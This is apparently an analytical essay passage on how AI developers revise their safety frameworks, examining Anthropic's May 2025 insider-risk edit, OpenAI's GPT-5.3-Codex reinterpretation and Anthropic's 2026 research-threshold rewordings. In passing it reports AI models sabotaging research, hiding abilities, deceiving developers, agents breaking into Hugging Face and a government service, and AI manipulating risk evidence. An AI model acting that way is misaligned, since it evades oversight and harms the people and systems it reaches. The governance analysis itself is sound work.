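The next date to add is the model's launch, since the developer should have finished its main safety tests by then. The system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing, can narrow the range of possible dates for the results. Claude Opus 4 learned from web pages collected up to March 2025, so its developers cannot have finished training it before that month. Anthropic's account of the release decision gives the steps but not their dates. An internal team tested the model and wrote a report, a second team criticised it, outside experts gave their views on the final results, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided.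 This sequence still helps to date the results, because so many steps are unlikely to fit into the last few days before a launch.

Announcements about earlier models are also worth reading, because developers sometimes say in them what they expect from the next one. A statement that the next model will probably need stronger safeguards is good evidence that the company already expected this when it revised those safeguards.

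The most useful documents give the date of the evidence separately from the date of publication. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) gave 20 August 2025 as the cutoff for evidence and 26 October as the date it finalised the text. If the company had loosened a related threshold in September, a reader would know that it already had the evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also helps readers date the evidence, because it requires each of the company's regular risk reports to cover its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

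Even a careful timeline has gaps. Outsiders rarely learn when someone first proposed a change, which scores that person had seen, or when the company realised that its safeguards would fall short. They usually don't know the planned launch date either, and it may have slipped. As a result, a revision that the board discussed for six months may look like a last-minute one, and a company that foresaw a bad result can publish its revision early enough to look innocent.

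### The security change eight days before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy change of May 2025 is the clearest case for the timing test. The ASL-3 security standard is supposed to protect a model's weights from most would-be thieves, including "internal employees". Anthropic changed the footnote that sets out which employees this phrase covers.

In version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk". It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly very capable employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, Anthropic promised to mitigate only "basic insider risk", and defined a basic insider as someone with neither persistent nor time-limited access to "systems that process model weights". Under this version, anyone who has that access, or can request it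 for a limited time, counts as a sophisticated insider and falls outside the standard.

An engineer with no ties to any government who can request an hour on such a system might decide to steal the weights and sell them. On a natural reading, the standard covered this engineer in March but not after the 14 May edit, so the edit loosened the standard. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

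| Date | Event | What Anthropic knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Publishes non-binding plans for ASL-3 security, including an end to persistent, high-privilege access to weights | Roughly what the standard would involve |
| After the February 2025 launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Decides to put stronger protections on its next top model | That it would soon be using the standard |
| 31 March 2025 | Version 2.1 takes effect with the broader promise on insiders | That the next model was on its way |
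| During training, exact dates unclear | Tests snapshots of Claude Opus 4 | Early scores, then later ones |
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 takes effect with the narrower promise | Very probably most of the scores, and the state of its own security |
| 22 May 2025 | Releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | That it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 |

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected publicly the day after the release. Greenblatt welcomed the new protections but argued that a company should not lower a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic had not said how many employees fell into the excluded group, and Greenblatt suspected that it might include a large share of the technical staff. Criminal groups often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. If the excluded group is that large, a company that doesn't guard against its own staff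 may not be well protected against organised criminals, whom the standard still covers.

Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had briefly broken its own policy, which required ASL-3 security once the company could not rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic reached that point before 14 May, and its defences met only the new wording, it was in breach until the wording changed. Greenblatt acknowledged innocent explanations. For example, the company might have used temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up, and the policy did allow interim measures that gave the same assurance. It might also have decided that the model needed ASL-3 only after 14 May, in which case it made a major safety decision within eight days of the launch. Greenblatt thought the immediate danger was small and gave Anthropic credit for publishing a marked-up copy of the change. Greenblatt's larger complaint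 was that outsiders could not check whether the company had complied.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried mainly about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past a model's defences. The "relatively small number" of employees who could steal the model did not change that risk much. For automated AI research, the other danger that called for ASL-3 security, it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights.

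Greenblatt disputed both arguments, but even if they are sound, they don't resolve the complaint about timing. Both thresholds were already in the March version, with the same security standard attached, so the arguments would have been just as good then. The change log lists no study, incident or discovery from the six weeks in between. Anthropic explained why the exclusion might be acceptable, but not why it introduced the exclusion eight days before first releasing a model under the standard.

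The most charitable explanation is that companies learn what a standard requires when they try to meet it. Anthropic describes more than 100 new controls, including a system for accessing the weights. An employee has to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the access soon expires. The new footnote distinguishes between insiders in much the same way, by excluding those who can request temporary access. Anthropic's security staff may have realised that this system would make theft harder for an employee with access but would not reliably prevent it, and then asked for a standard they could meet. The new text would then be more honest than the old one. But Anthropic would also have lowered a requirement because it couldn't meet it, which is what Greenblatt objected to.

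Some evidence counts in Anthropic's favour. In a trial for the Anthropic system card, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only basic internet resources. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable. A company trying to avoid ASL-3 could have cited that result, but Anthropic decided it was too close to the limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. Anthropic was evidently willing to accept the standard as a whole, though it had planned to do so for months.

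Anthropic calls version 2.2 a "minor revision". Whether it was minor depends largely on how many employees can get access, and "relatively small" is hard to check. Anthropic did not treat the gap as trivial, since *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the announcement that accompanied the model, listed defences against more sophisticated insiders among the things the company would keep improving.

The change fails the timing test, because Anthropic had long expected to apply the standard and must have known a lot about its own defences when it rewrote the footnote. That doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its policy or made the change to avoid a delay. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by publishing how many employees are in the excluded group and stating whether its security on 13 May met the March wording.

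### What would make late changes easier to trust

A notice period would force a developer to wait between publishing a looser rule and relying on it. In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required it to publish changes before they took effect, but set no minimum gap. With 30 days' notice, a change published on 14 May would have taken effect on 13 June, so Anthropic would have had to meet the March standard for Claude Opus 4 or delay the release. Anthropic has since relaxed this rule, and may now publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A legal deadline for publishing a change does not create this wait if it is counted from the day the change takes effect.

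A notice period should apply only when a company loosens a rule, since there is no reason to delay a stricter one. The length of the period also matters, because a company that foresees a problem early enough can simply publish its revision earlier. Anthropic was already developing its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, so it could have foreseen a problem with the insider rule well over 30 days before it released Claude Opus 4. With notice, outsiders would at least have time to object before the launch, whereas Greenblatt objected a day after it.

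A stricter remedy is to apply a looser rule only to later models. Evans describes a version of this for very large trials, where researchers choose an endpoint using the first stage and then test it only on data collected afterwards. Alder could likewise adopt its new pass mark in June but hold the model that scored 24 to the old one. If the ten networks really are flawed, the launch has to wait for an unnecessary filter. That delay is a real drawback, but it affects only one release.

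Developers would have to define "later" carefully, because they release many variants of the same model and are often already training the next one. The safest definition would cover only models whose training began after the company published the change. A company may also keep the weights of several models on the same systems. In that case, it would have to secure those systems to the stricter standard until it retired the older model or moved it elsewhere.

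The easiest remedy is to judge the current model under both the old and new texts and publish both verdicts. Alder would report that its model broke into 24 networks, which is above the old mark and below the new one. Readers would then know what the revision had allowed and could focus on whether the ten networks were flawed. If a model got the same verdict under both texts, the date of the change would hardly matter for that model. Medical researchers already do something similar when they declare a changed outcome. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study at the end and said so.

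Judging under both the old and new texts works best for a narrow edit, such as a new pass mark or one of Anthropic's 2026 threshold rewordings. It is harder after a complete rewrite, because an old rule may have no counterpart in the new text. The developer would also be applying the old text to itself, and a phrase like "most insider risk" is vague enough to make passing easy. An outside auditor with access to the security records could apply the old text more credibly. Anthropic could still commission such a check for Claude Opus 4, because both versions of the footnote are public and the company should have records of who could access the weights in May 2025.

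## Who approved the change and who could have refused

Anthropic's chief executive could not change the insider rule alone in May 2025, because the company's policy required the board's approval. But a board's approval is weak evidence that a change was justified if the board was unlikely to refuse.

The approval test has three questions: who proposed the change, who had to agree to it, and whether any of those people could have refused without losing something.

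Suppose Alder's chief executive proposes raising the pass mark to 30 and needs the head of safety to agree. The head of safety reports to the chief executive and owns shares that will gain value if the July launch goes ahead, so refusing would put both their job and their finances at risk. A retired grid engineer on a fixed fee, whom Alder cannot dismiss for two years, would risk little by refusing. But the engineer would need to see the ten flawed networks and know about the score of 24, because even an independent person has little basis for refusing if they see only what Alder chooses to show.

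### Four kinds of say

Companies often describe the role of boards and committees as "oversight" or "consultation", which can suggest more power than these bodies have. The table sorts these roles by what happens when the body objects. Two of its examples involve the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of Anthropic's board.

| Kind of say | If the body objects | Example |
|---|---|---|
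| Information | Nothing has to happen, because others have already decided | The LTBT, when Anthropic's executives send it a risk report they have approved |
| Consultation | The people who decide can overrule it | The LTBT, on changes to Anthropic's policy |
| Approval | The change cannot take effect | Anthropic's board, on changes to the policy |
| Veto | The change stops, even though others have approved it | OpenAI's board, which can reverse the decisions of senior leadership |

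A change that needs a body's approval has to wait until the body gives it, but a change that the body can only veto goes ahead unless somebody notices it and acts.

### Anthropic's board and its trust

Under the current policy, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust). The board can refuse a change, but its directors are responsible for the company's commercial health as well as its safety. Anthropic set up the trust with trustees who have no financial stake in the company, so they have less to lose from a delayed launch and could refuse more freely, but they have only an advisory role in policy changes.

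The trust's advice carries some weight because the trust can elect directors, and a board that kept ignoring the advice might be replaced. But replacing directors is slow, so this power does little to stop a single amendment.

In April 2026 the trust gained more direct powers. It can now request an outside review of any of Anthropic's risk reports, in public or in private. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers and has to brief it regularly. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. They receive the report with only the redactions that Anthropic needs for legal reasons, and they may criticise the company publicly as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

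These powers help the trust stay informed, but they apply to risk reports and not to amendments. Reviewers' comments may also arrive after the decision, because Anthropic sends a report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having reviews finished before the board and the trust look at a report. A reviewer could still expose a bad amendment indirectly, since each report has to discuss whether Anthropic's models have crossed its thresholds, and the reviewer could point out that the answer was different under the old wording.

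The trust can refuse approval in one case. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic adds beyond what rivals' systems already impose, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This safeguard matters more now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. But the policy doesn't specify who decides when marginal risk plays a "major role", and the executives who would otherwise approve the report on their own have a say in how its argument is framed.

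Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers procedure and leaves out "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the board approved a change without asking whether it should have. In its change log, Anthropic explains what it changed but doesn't say whether the trust objected or whether the board ever sent a proposal back. If Anthropic published the trust's advice alongside each amendment, readers could tell whether consultation made any difference.

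### OpenAI's two frameworks

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, amendments go through the same steps as decisions on safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, senior leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The people who want to launch a model can therefore also approve a looser threshold for it, unless the board intervenes.

The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and explains how the company meets its legal duties. The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and five named officers, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, may propose changes. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates the framework needs. The company then presents material updates to the board's safety committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible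 for compliance in the EU.

OpenAI presents these updates to the two boards "for oversight". The section is headed "Update and approval process", but it doesn't name anyone who has to approve a change. The boards may well be able to block one in practice, since directors usually have powers that a policy document leaves out. From the text alone, a reader can record only that the boards are informed of changes, because OpenAI has not committed to waiting for their approval.

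Google DeepMind's framework doesn't name the body that decides whether a risk is acceptable, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the people who decide also run the product, or whether they have ever refused anything.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about their compliance. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Brookings says developers also send regulators quarterly summaries and must report serious incidents. With each new model, large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how third parties were involved, according to the law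 firm Goodwin (2025).

SB 53 gives no official the power to approve or reject a change. A company that doubles a threshold, publishes the new text and gives a poor reason has met its duty to explain the change. The attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks its framework or misleads the public about it, but cannot require it to keep the old threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law's demands as a low floor. A company adopts a plan of its choice and changes it as needed, but must not violate it or lie about it.

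The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to record how and why they changed their framework, with a version number and a date, and to give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming an update. The AI Office does not approve updates in advance, but it can later object that a weakened framework no longer meets the code. The European Commission has more power over the models themselves, because the AI Act lets it require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market.

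These duties may not apply to the documents most readers follow. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI now designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law but keeps its thresholds for the most serious risks in the Preparedness Framework. A company with two documents might be able to loosen the better-known one without having to justify the change under SB 53, as long as it left the legal one unchanged. OpenAI has reduced this possibility by promising to keep the legal document up to date with its policies. Anyone judging a revision needs to know which document the company changed and whether the other still contains the old rule.

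Lawmakers and regulators have more influence when they specify which dangers a framework must cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but the EU code requires signatories to address harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's legal framework includes it. The company's executives cannot remove it without falling short of the code. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to watch for misuse after release. It has written risk tiers for the other dangers but not for manipulation, which therefore still has no threshold that could delay a launch.

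California is still working out how to apply its law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and governments check what the companies claim. So far, the first part is further along than the second. A year after California passed the law, the report still lists basic design choices to be made, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. It also concludes that the state needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

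That assessment comes from people who broadly favour the approach, and some of them have since moved to organisations with a stake in it. Ziosi and colleagues disclose that one writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the California agency that handles incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. They argue that the law produces evidence on which governments can base later rules, and New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. For someone judging a revision, the main benefit is that a company has to give its reasons in public, and officials can compare those reasons with what it does.

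Officials can also use older laws, but usually after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. The threat of legal action might make a board more careful about approving a looser rule, but it doesn't let anyone outside the company refuse the rule beforehand.

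### Changing a rule without amending it

A company can avoid all these procedures by reinterpreting the threshold instead of amending it. Alder's threshold applies to a model that breaks into 20 practice networks "unaided". Suppose the model that broke into 24 used a free hacking program on six of them. Alder's head of safety decides that this counts as aid, which brings the score down to 18. The model no longer needs the filter, but because Alder hasn't amended anything, the board has nothing to approve and the change log has no new entry.

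No framework can cover every case in advance, so someone has to interpret it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation" and also proposes amendments. The officer could therefore take a doubtful point to the board as an amendment or settle it alone as interpretation.

Companies can also change their stand-in tests without amending the framework. Anthropic dropped its preset tests in October 2024 partly because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. That reason is sensible, since directors are poorly placed to judge a new virology exam every few months. But the change took decisions about tests away from the board, and those decisions can matter as much as the wording of a threshold.

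#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI made the best-known reinterpretation. On 5 February 2026 it published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* for a new coding model, the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework attached safeguards against misalignment to that level. These are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages research while the company uses it internally.

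In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that this part of the framework was "ambiguous". A reader might think that every model at High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards before large-scale internal use. OpenAI explained that it meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, so it concluded that the safeguards were not required. It promised to make this clearer in later versions of the framework.

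*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's new law. The group argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

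OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. Its spokesperson said the model had gone through the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy. The company based that conclusion on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

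OpenAI's reading is reasonable as a view of the danger. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of its plans after an hour is unlikely to escape from a company or sabotage its research. OpenAI also published the reinterpretation, though it could have kept it from critics.

The evidence for applying that reading to this model was much weaker. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. The new reading made a required safeguard depend on an ability that the company had demoted to a research category ten months earlier. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier ones in simple simulated settings. It noted that such gains might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model being unable to do harm.

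OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it counted the lack of evidence in the model's favour. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, its proxy tests might not have been enough to rule out long-range autonomy.

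Under the alternative reading, the framework would have required a formal report on internal safeguards, and OpenAI would have had to build better monitoring or limit its own use of the model. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, and the company said such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to support that report.

The reinterpretation does badly on the approval test. The Safety Advisory Group helped judge whether the model had long-range autonomy, but OpenAI did not name anyone who had approved the new reading of the rule. An amendment would have needed the group's recommendation and leadership's decision, and it would have given the board committee a specific change to examine. OpenAI instead explained the new reading in a note in the system card for the model that benefited from it, so outsiders had only the company's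 word for what it had originally meant.

In July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place, according to Fortune (2026). The break-in made the danger those safeguards address harder to dismiss as theoretical, but it involved later models, so it doesn't settle what the framework required in February.

When a contract is ambiguous, many courts tend to prefer the reading that is worse for the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. A reader can treat safety frameworks the same way. If a company announces that a rule means less than it appears to, the reader should record this as a loosening, date it to the first model that benefited, and ask who approved it. To find unannounced reinterpretations, the reader has to list the safeguards that the framework requires for a new model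 and check the system card for each one.

### Letting outsiders decide

The obvious remedy is to let someone outside the company decide. Anthropic favours this in principle. Its policy says that third-party governance, with outsiders judging whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do some of this work voluntarily until governments set up such a system.

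In September 2026 the three largest American developers began to plan such a body. OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In July Hassabis had called for an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. Later in September, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, described a plan to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

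The planned authority would set rules for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing safety commitments, according to 李's article for a Chinese financial news site, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. That last task is directly relevant to cases like GPT-5.3-Codex, because an outside body could say what an ambiguous promise requires before a company has to keep it. But the founders have not said what powers the authority would have to enforce its rules, or whether a member would need its consent to loosen a threshold.

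The AI companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and generally needs its approval to change its own rules. The companies' plan leaves out this oversight. A body funded by three companies could refuse a change that one of them wanted if the other two objected, but it would be much less likely to refuse a change that all three wanted. All three may have wanted the same change when they each gave up their thresholds for self-replication.

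Rivals worry that the body would be too strict with everyone else. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the body would become a barrier to developers of open models. However, the founders don't expect to assess most of those developers in the first round.

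Competition law is a related difficulty, because rivals that agree on when to delay their products may be breaking it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp is more open to private standards. In The Monopoly Problem's *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), he doubts that it is enough for courts and regulators to deal with dangerous AI products after they cause harm. If it were, he argues, it would be hard to explain why so many other industries, from building materials to electrical goods, have bodies that set standards in advance.

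There is less agreement on who should oversee such a body. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* for independent standards and audits, and against a regulator that the White House controls. This matters for the approval test because an official who can lose a job for annoying the president is not free to refuse either. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few executives and officials are making these choices without political accountability, and wants any new structure to represent the public. A panel of independent experts might satisfy Gadinis but still give the public no say.

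In November 2026 the Australian government announced plans for a new AI safety regulator, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics service in June. The proposed duties include outside evaluation of models and continuing disclosure of safety frameworks, according to White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. With both, the regulator could see when a company had loosened a threshold and what its models could do at the time. To refuse the change, it would also need the power to keep the old threshold in force, and White describes no such power.

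## Whether the published reasons justify the change

Anthropic changed two of its danger thresholds in 2026. No regulator or outside reviewer could have blocked the changes, so readers have to judge them largely by the reasons the company published. Some of those reasons are a few words in a change log, but one describes a hypothetical case in enough detail to check with arithmetic.

The reasons test consists of four checks:

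- Does the reason name the harm that the threshold was meant to prevent?
- Does it cite evidence that the developer lacked when it wrote the previous version?
- Would the developer have accepted the same reasoning if it had pointed the other way?
- Does the new wording still cover the cases that the old one was meant to cover?

The third check is whether the developer would apply the same reasoning if it made the threshold stricter. Alder raised its pass mark because ten of its practice networks were too easy. If its engineers had instead found ten that were harder than any real power company's network, because someone had configured them badly, the same reasoning would have required Alder to lower the mark. If Alder would have left the mark alone, it corrects its mistakes in only one direction. Outsiders can't test this directly, but they can look at how the developer has treated similar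 problems that called for more caution.

An edit that only clarifies a threshold doesn't need new evidence, since anyone can find a drafting mistake by rereading. If an edit changes which models count, the developer should support it with a finding, or at least explain why it missed the problem before. Anthropic's reasons for narrowing its insider rule in May 2025 included neither.

### The wording, version by version

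Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) rewrote the policy and dropped the company's promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do. Since then, Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once.

| Threshold and version | What meets it | Anthropic's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
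| Automated research, 3.0 (24 February) | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Starting point |
| Automated research, 3.1 (2 April) | Models that could replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost, or progress at double the pace expected without AI's help | Readers had found the definition unclear |
| Automated research, 3.4 (8 July) | As in April, but the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen sustained without significant help from AI | A steady overall pace should not count |
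| Novel weapons, 3.0 (24 February) | A model that can "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Starting point |
| Novel weapons, 3.3 (26 May) | A model that can stand in for scarce world-leading specialists in making and using weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19 | To "better track the threat model of concern" |

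Anthropic appears not to have published a later version than 3.4 by early December 2026.

The company still has something to lose when a model crosses the research threshold. It must then get an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report it publishes on that model. If it also has a clear lead over every rival, it must delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

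### What the July definition requires

Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could do all the work of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, though there is also a second way to meet it. If that staff cost $200 million a year, models that could replace it for $1 billion a year would count. The cost allowance makes the rule stricter, because models can meet it long before replacing people would save money. But the models must be able to replace the "entire" staff, so models that could replace nine researchers in ten would not meet this rule.

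The other situation is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the pace. As in the 2024 policy, that means two years of progress in one, so the yearly gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the yearly gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The doubling counts only if automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, plausibly explains a substantial part of it. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) required only that the trend "could" do so. This edit makes the threshold slightly harder to meet, but the July change log doesn't mention it.

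Anthropic has also changed the baseline it compares the pace of progress with. In February the baseline was the average pace from 2018 to 2024. In April Anthropic replaced it with an estimate of how fast AI would be progressing now without significant help from AI. In July it kept that estimate and added a second baseline, the fastest pace it had observed over at least three generations of models without such help. Progress has to be twice as fast as the higher of the two.

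Anthropic gave a sensible reason for the April edit on its website. Readers had pointed out that the February definition could refer to either the speed of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and the company confirmed that it meant the speed of progress, which was always the more natural reading. But Anthropic did not mention there the new baseline or the new way to meet the threshold by replacing the staff, and it described the edit as no significant change of substance.

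The choice of reading soon mattered. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published the same month, reported a survey in which technical staff estimated, on average, that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. If the threshold had meant a doubling of researchers' productivity, Mythos Preview would have crossed it.

### When AI doubles the pace and progress looks normal

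The new baseline created the problem that Anthropic fixed in July. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while everything else that drives progress slows by half. An ordinary year's progress is a ninefold gain, so half of it is a threefold gain, because 3 × 3 = 9.

| | Gain in a year |
|---|---|
| The old pace, without AI's help | 9-fold |
| Today's pace without AI's help, after the slowdown | 3-fold |
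| Today's pace with AI's help | 9-fold |
| Pace needed under the April wording | 9-fold |
| Pace needed under the July wording | 81-fold |

Under the April wording, the threshold is met because AI has doubled the pace of research from what it would be without AI. The July wording also requires double the old pace. To get from threefold to 81-fold, AI would have to quadruple the pace, since 3⁴ is 81.

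Anthropic says it excludes this case because it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds up development again. If other factors keep slowing progress by as much as AI speeds it up, progress will continue at its old pace instead of accelerating. This reason refers to a specific harm. Anthropic cites no new evidence, only "further issues that have come up in discussion", but people can find a gap in a definition by discussing it.

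The February wording supports Anthropic here. A steady ninefold pace would not have counted under that wording either, because it would not have fitted two years of 2018 to 2024 progress into one. It counted for only about three months, because of a change that Anthropic hadn't explained. On this point, the July edit looks more like an attempt to fix a drafting mistake than a new attempt to move the threshold.

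Whether the argument holds depends on why everything else slowed down. If researchers have already made the easy discoveries, the slowdown will probably last and may get worse, so Anthropic's expectation of a steady pace is reasonable. But if a chip shortage caused it, progress would jump from ninefold to 81-fold a year when the shortage ended, without any change in the models. The definition covers a doubling that Anthropic "expects" as well as one it observes, so the company could act before the shortage ended, but only if it forecast the chip market correctly.

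AI's contribution might also keep growing. If AI tripled the slowed pace the following year, the yearly gain would be 27-fold, still well short of 81-fold. Anthropic wrote in April that it intended the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress became extremely fast. If the contribution from factors other than AI had slowed, the July wording would trigger the threshold later than that.

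This threshold also carries a danger besides speed. Anthropic warns in its policy that by then AI systems might do much of the research behind a company's own risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. In the example, AI is responsible for half of all progress, so the company depends on it heavily even though the pace looks normal. A separate threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, covers part of this danger, and Anthropic already treats that threshold as applying to its recent models. But Anthropic recommends stronger evidence and controls at the research threshold.

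In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reported that its models had been improving faster than before, but argued that AI's contribution mattered, not the overall pace. In July it decided that a large contribution from AI doesn't count unless the overall pace rises too. Requiring both is coherent, since a runaway loop would eventually show both. But Anthropic's case is weaker because it settled each question in the way that made the threshold harder to meet.

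The policy notes that Anthropic might sensibly add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for lighter safeguards. Such a threshold for AI's contribution alone, regardless of the overall pace, would cover the excluded case without treating it as an emergency.

### How close the models are to automating research

A model would cross the April line but not the July line if AI's help had doubled the pace of progress but the overall pace was less than twice the old pace. Anthropic's evidence suggests that no released model has done this, but that conclusion depends on an estimate that outsiders can't check.

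The estimate concerns how much progress speeds up when researchers become more productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so fourfold productivity doesn't bring fourfold progress. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview less than doubled the pace of progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. If the pace of progress rises as a power of productivity, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, because 40 to the power of 0.19 is about 2. Fourfold productivity would then raise the pace by a factor of about 1.3. With an exponent of 0.5, it would double the pace, and Mythos Preview would have been at the April threshold. The system card doesn't include the estimates behind this calculation.

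The overall pace is easier to measure. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmark results into a single score, plots its best models over time, and compares the recent slope with an earlier one. With Mythos Preview included, the recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the company divided the line, and most of that range is above a doubling.

Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the change. It had interviewed the people who made the advances, and they said they had done so without much help from the models of the time. The company called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more of those details. It also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller or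 different than people first thought. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias, since it focused on the positive claims. It may therefore have missed cases where people underestimated the model.

The evidence on whether models can replace researchers is weaker still. Anthropic's models now beat the best human results on almost all of its automated research tests, so the company relies on the judgement of its own staff. Its February 2026 risk report argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report based its conclusion mainly on an internal survey of 16 people. The report's inference also has a gap, because a model could greatly speed up research without replacing anyone.

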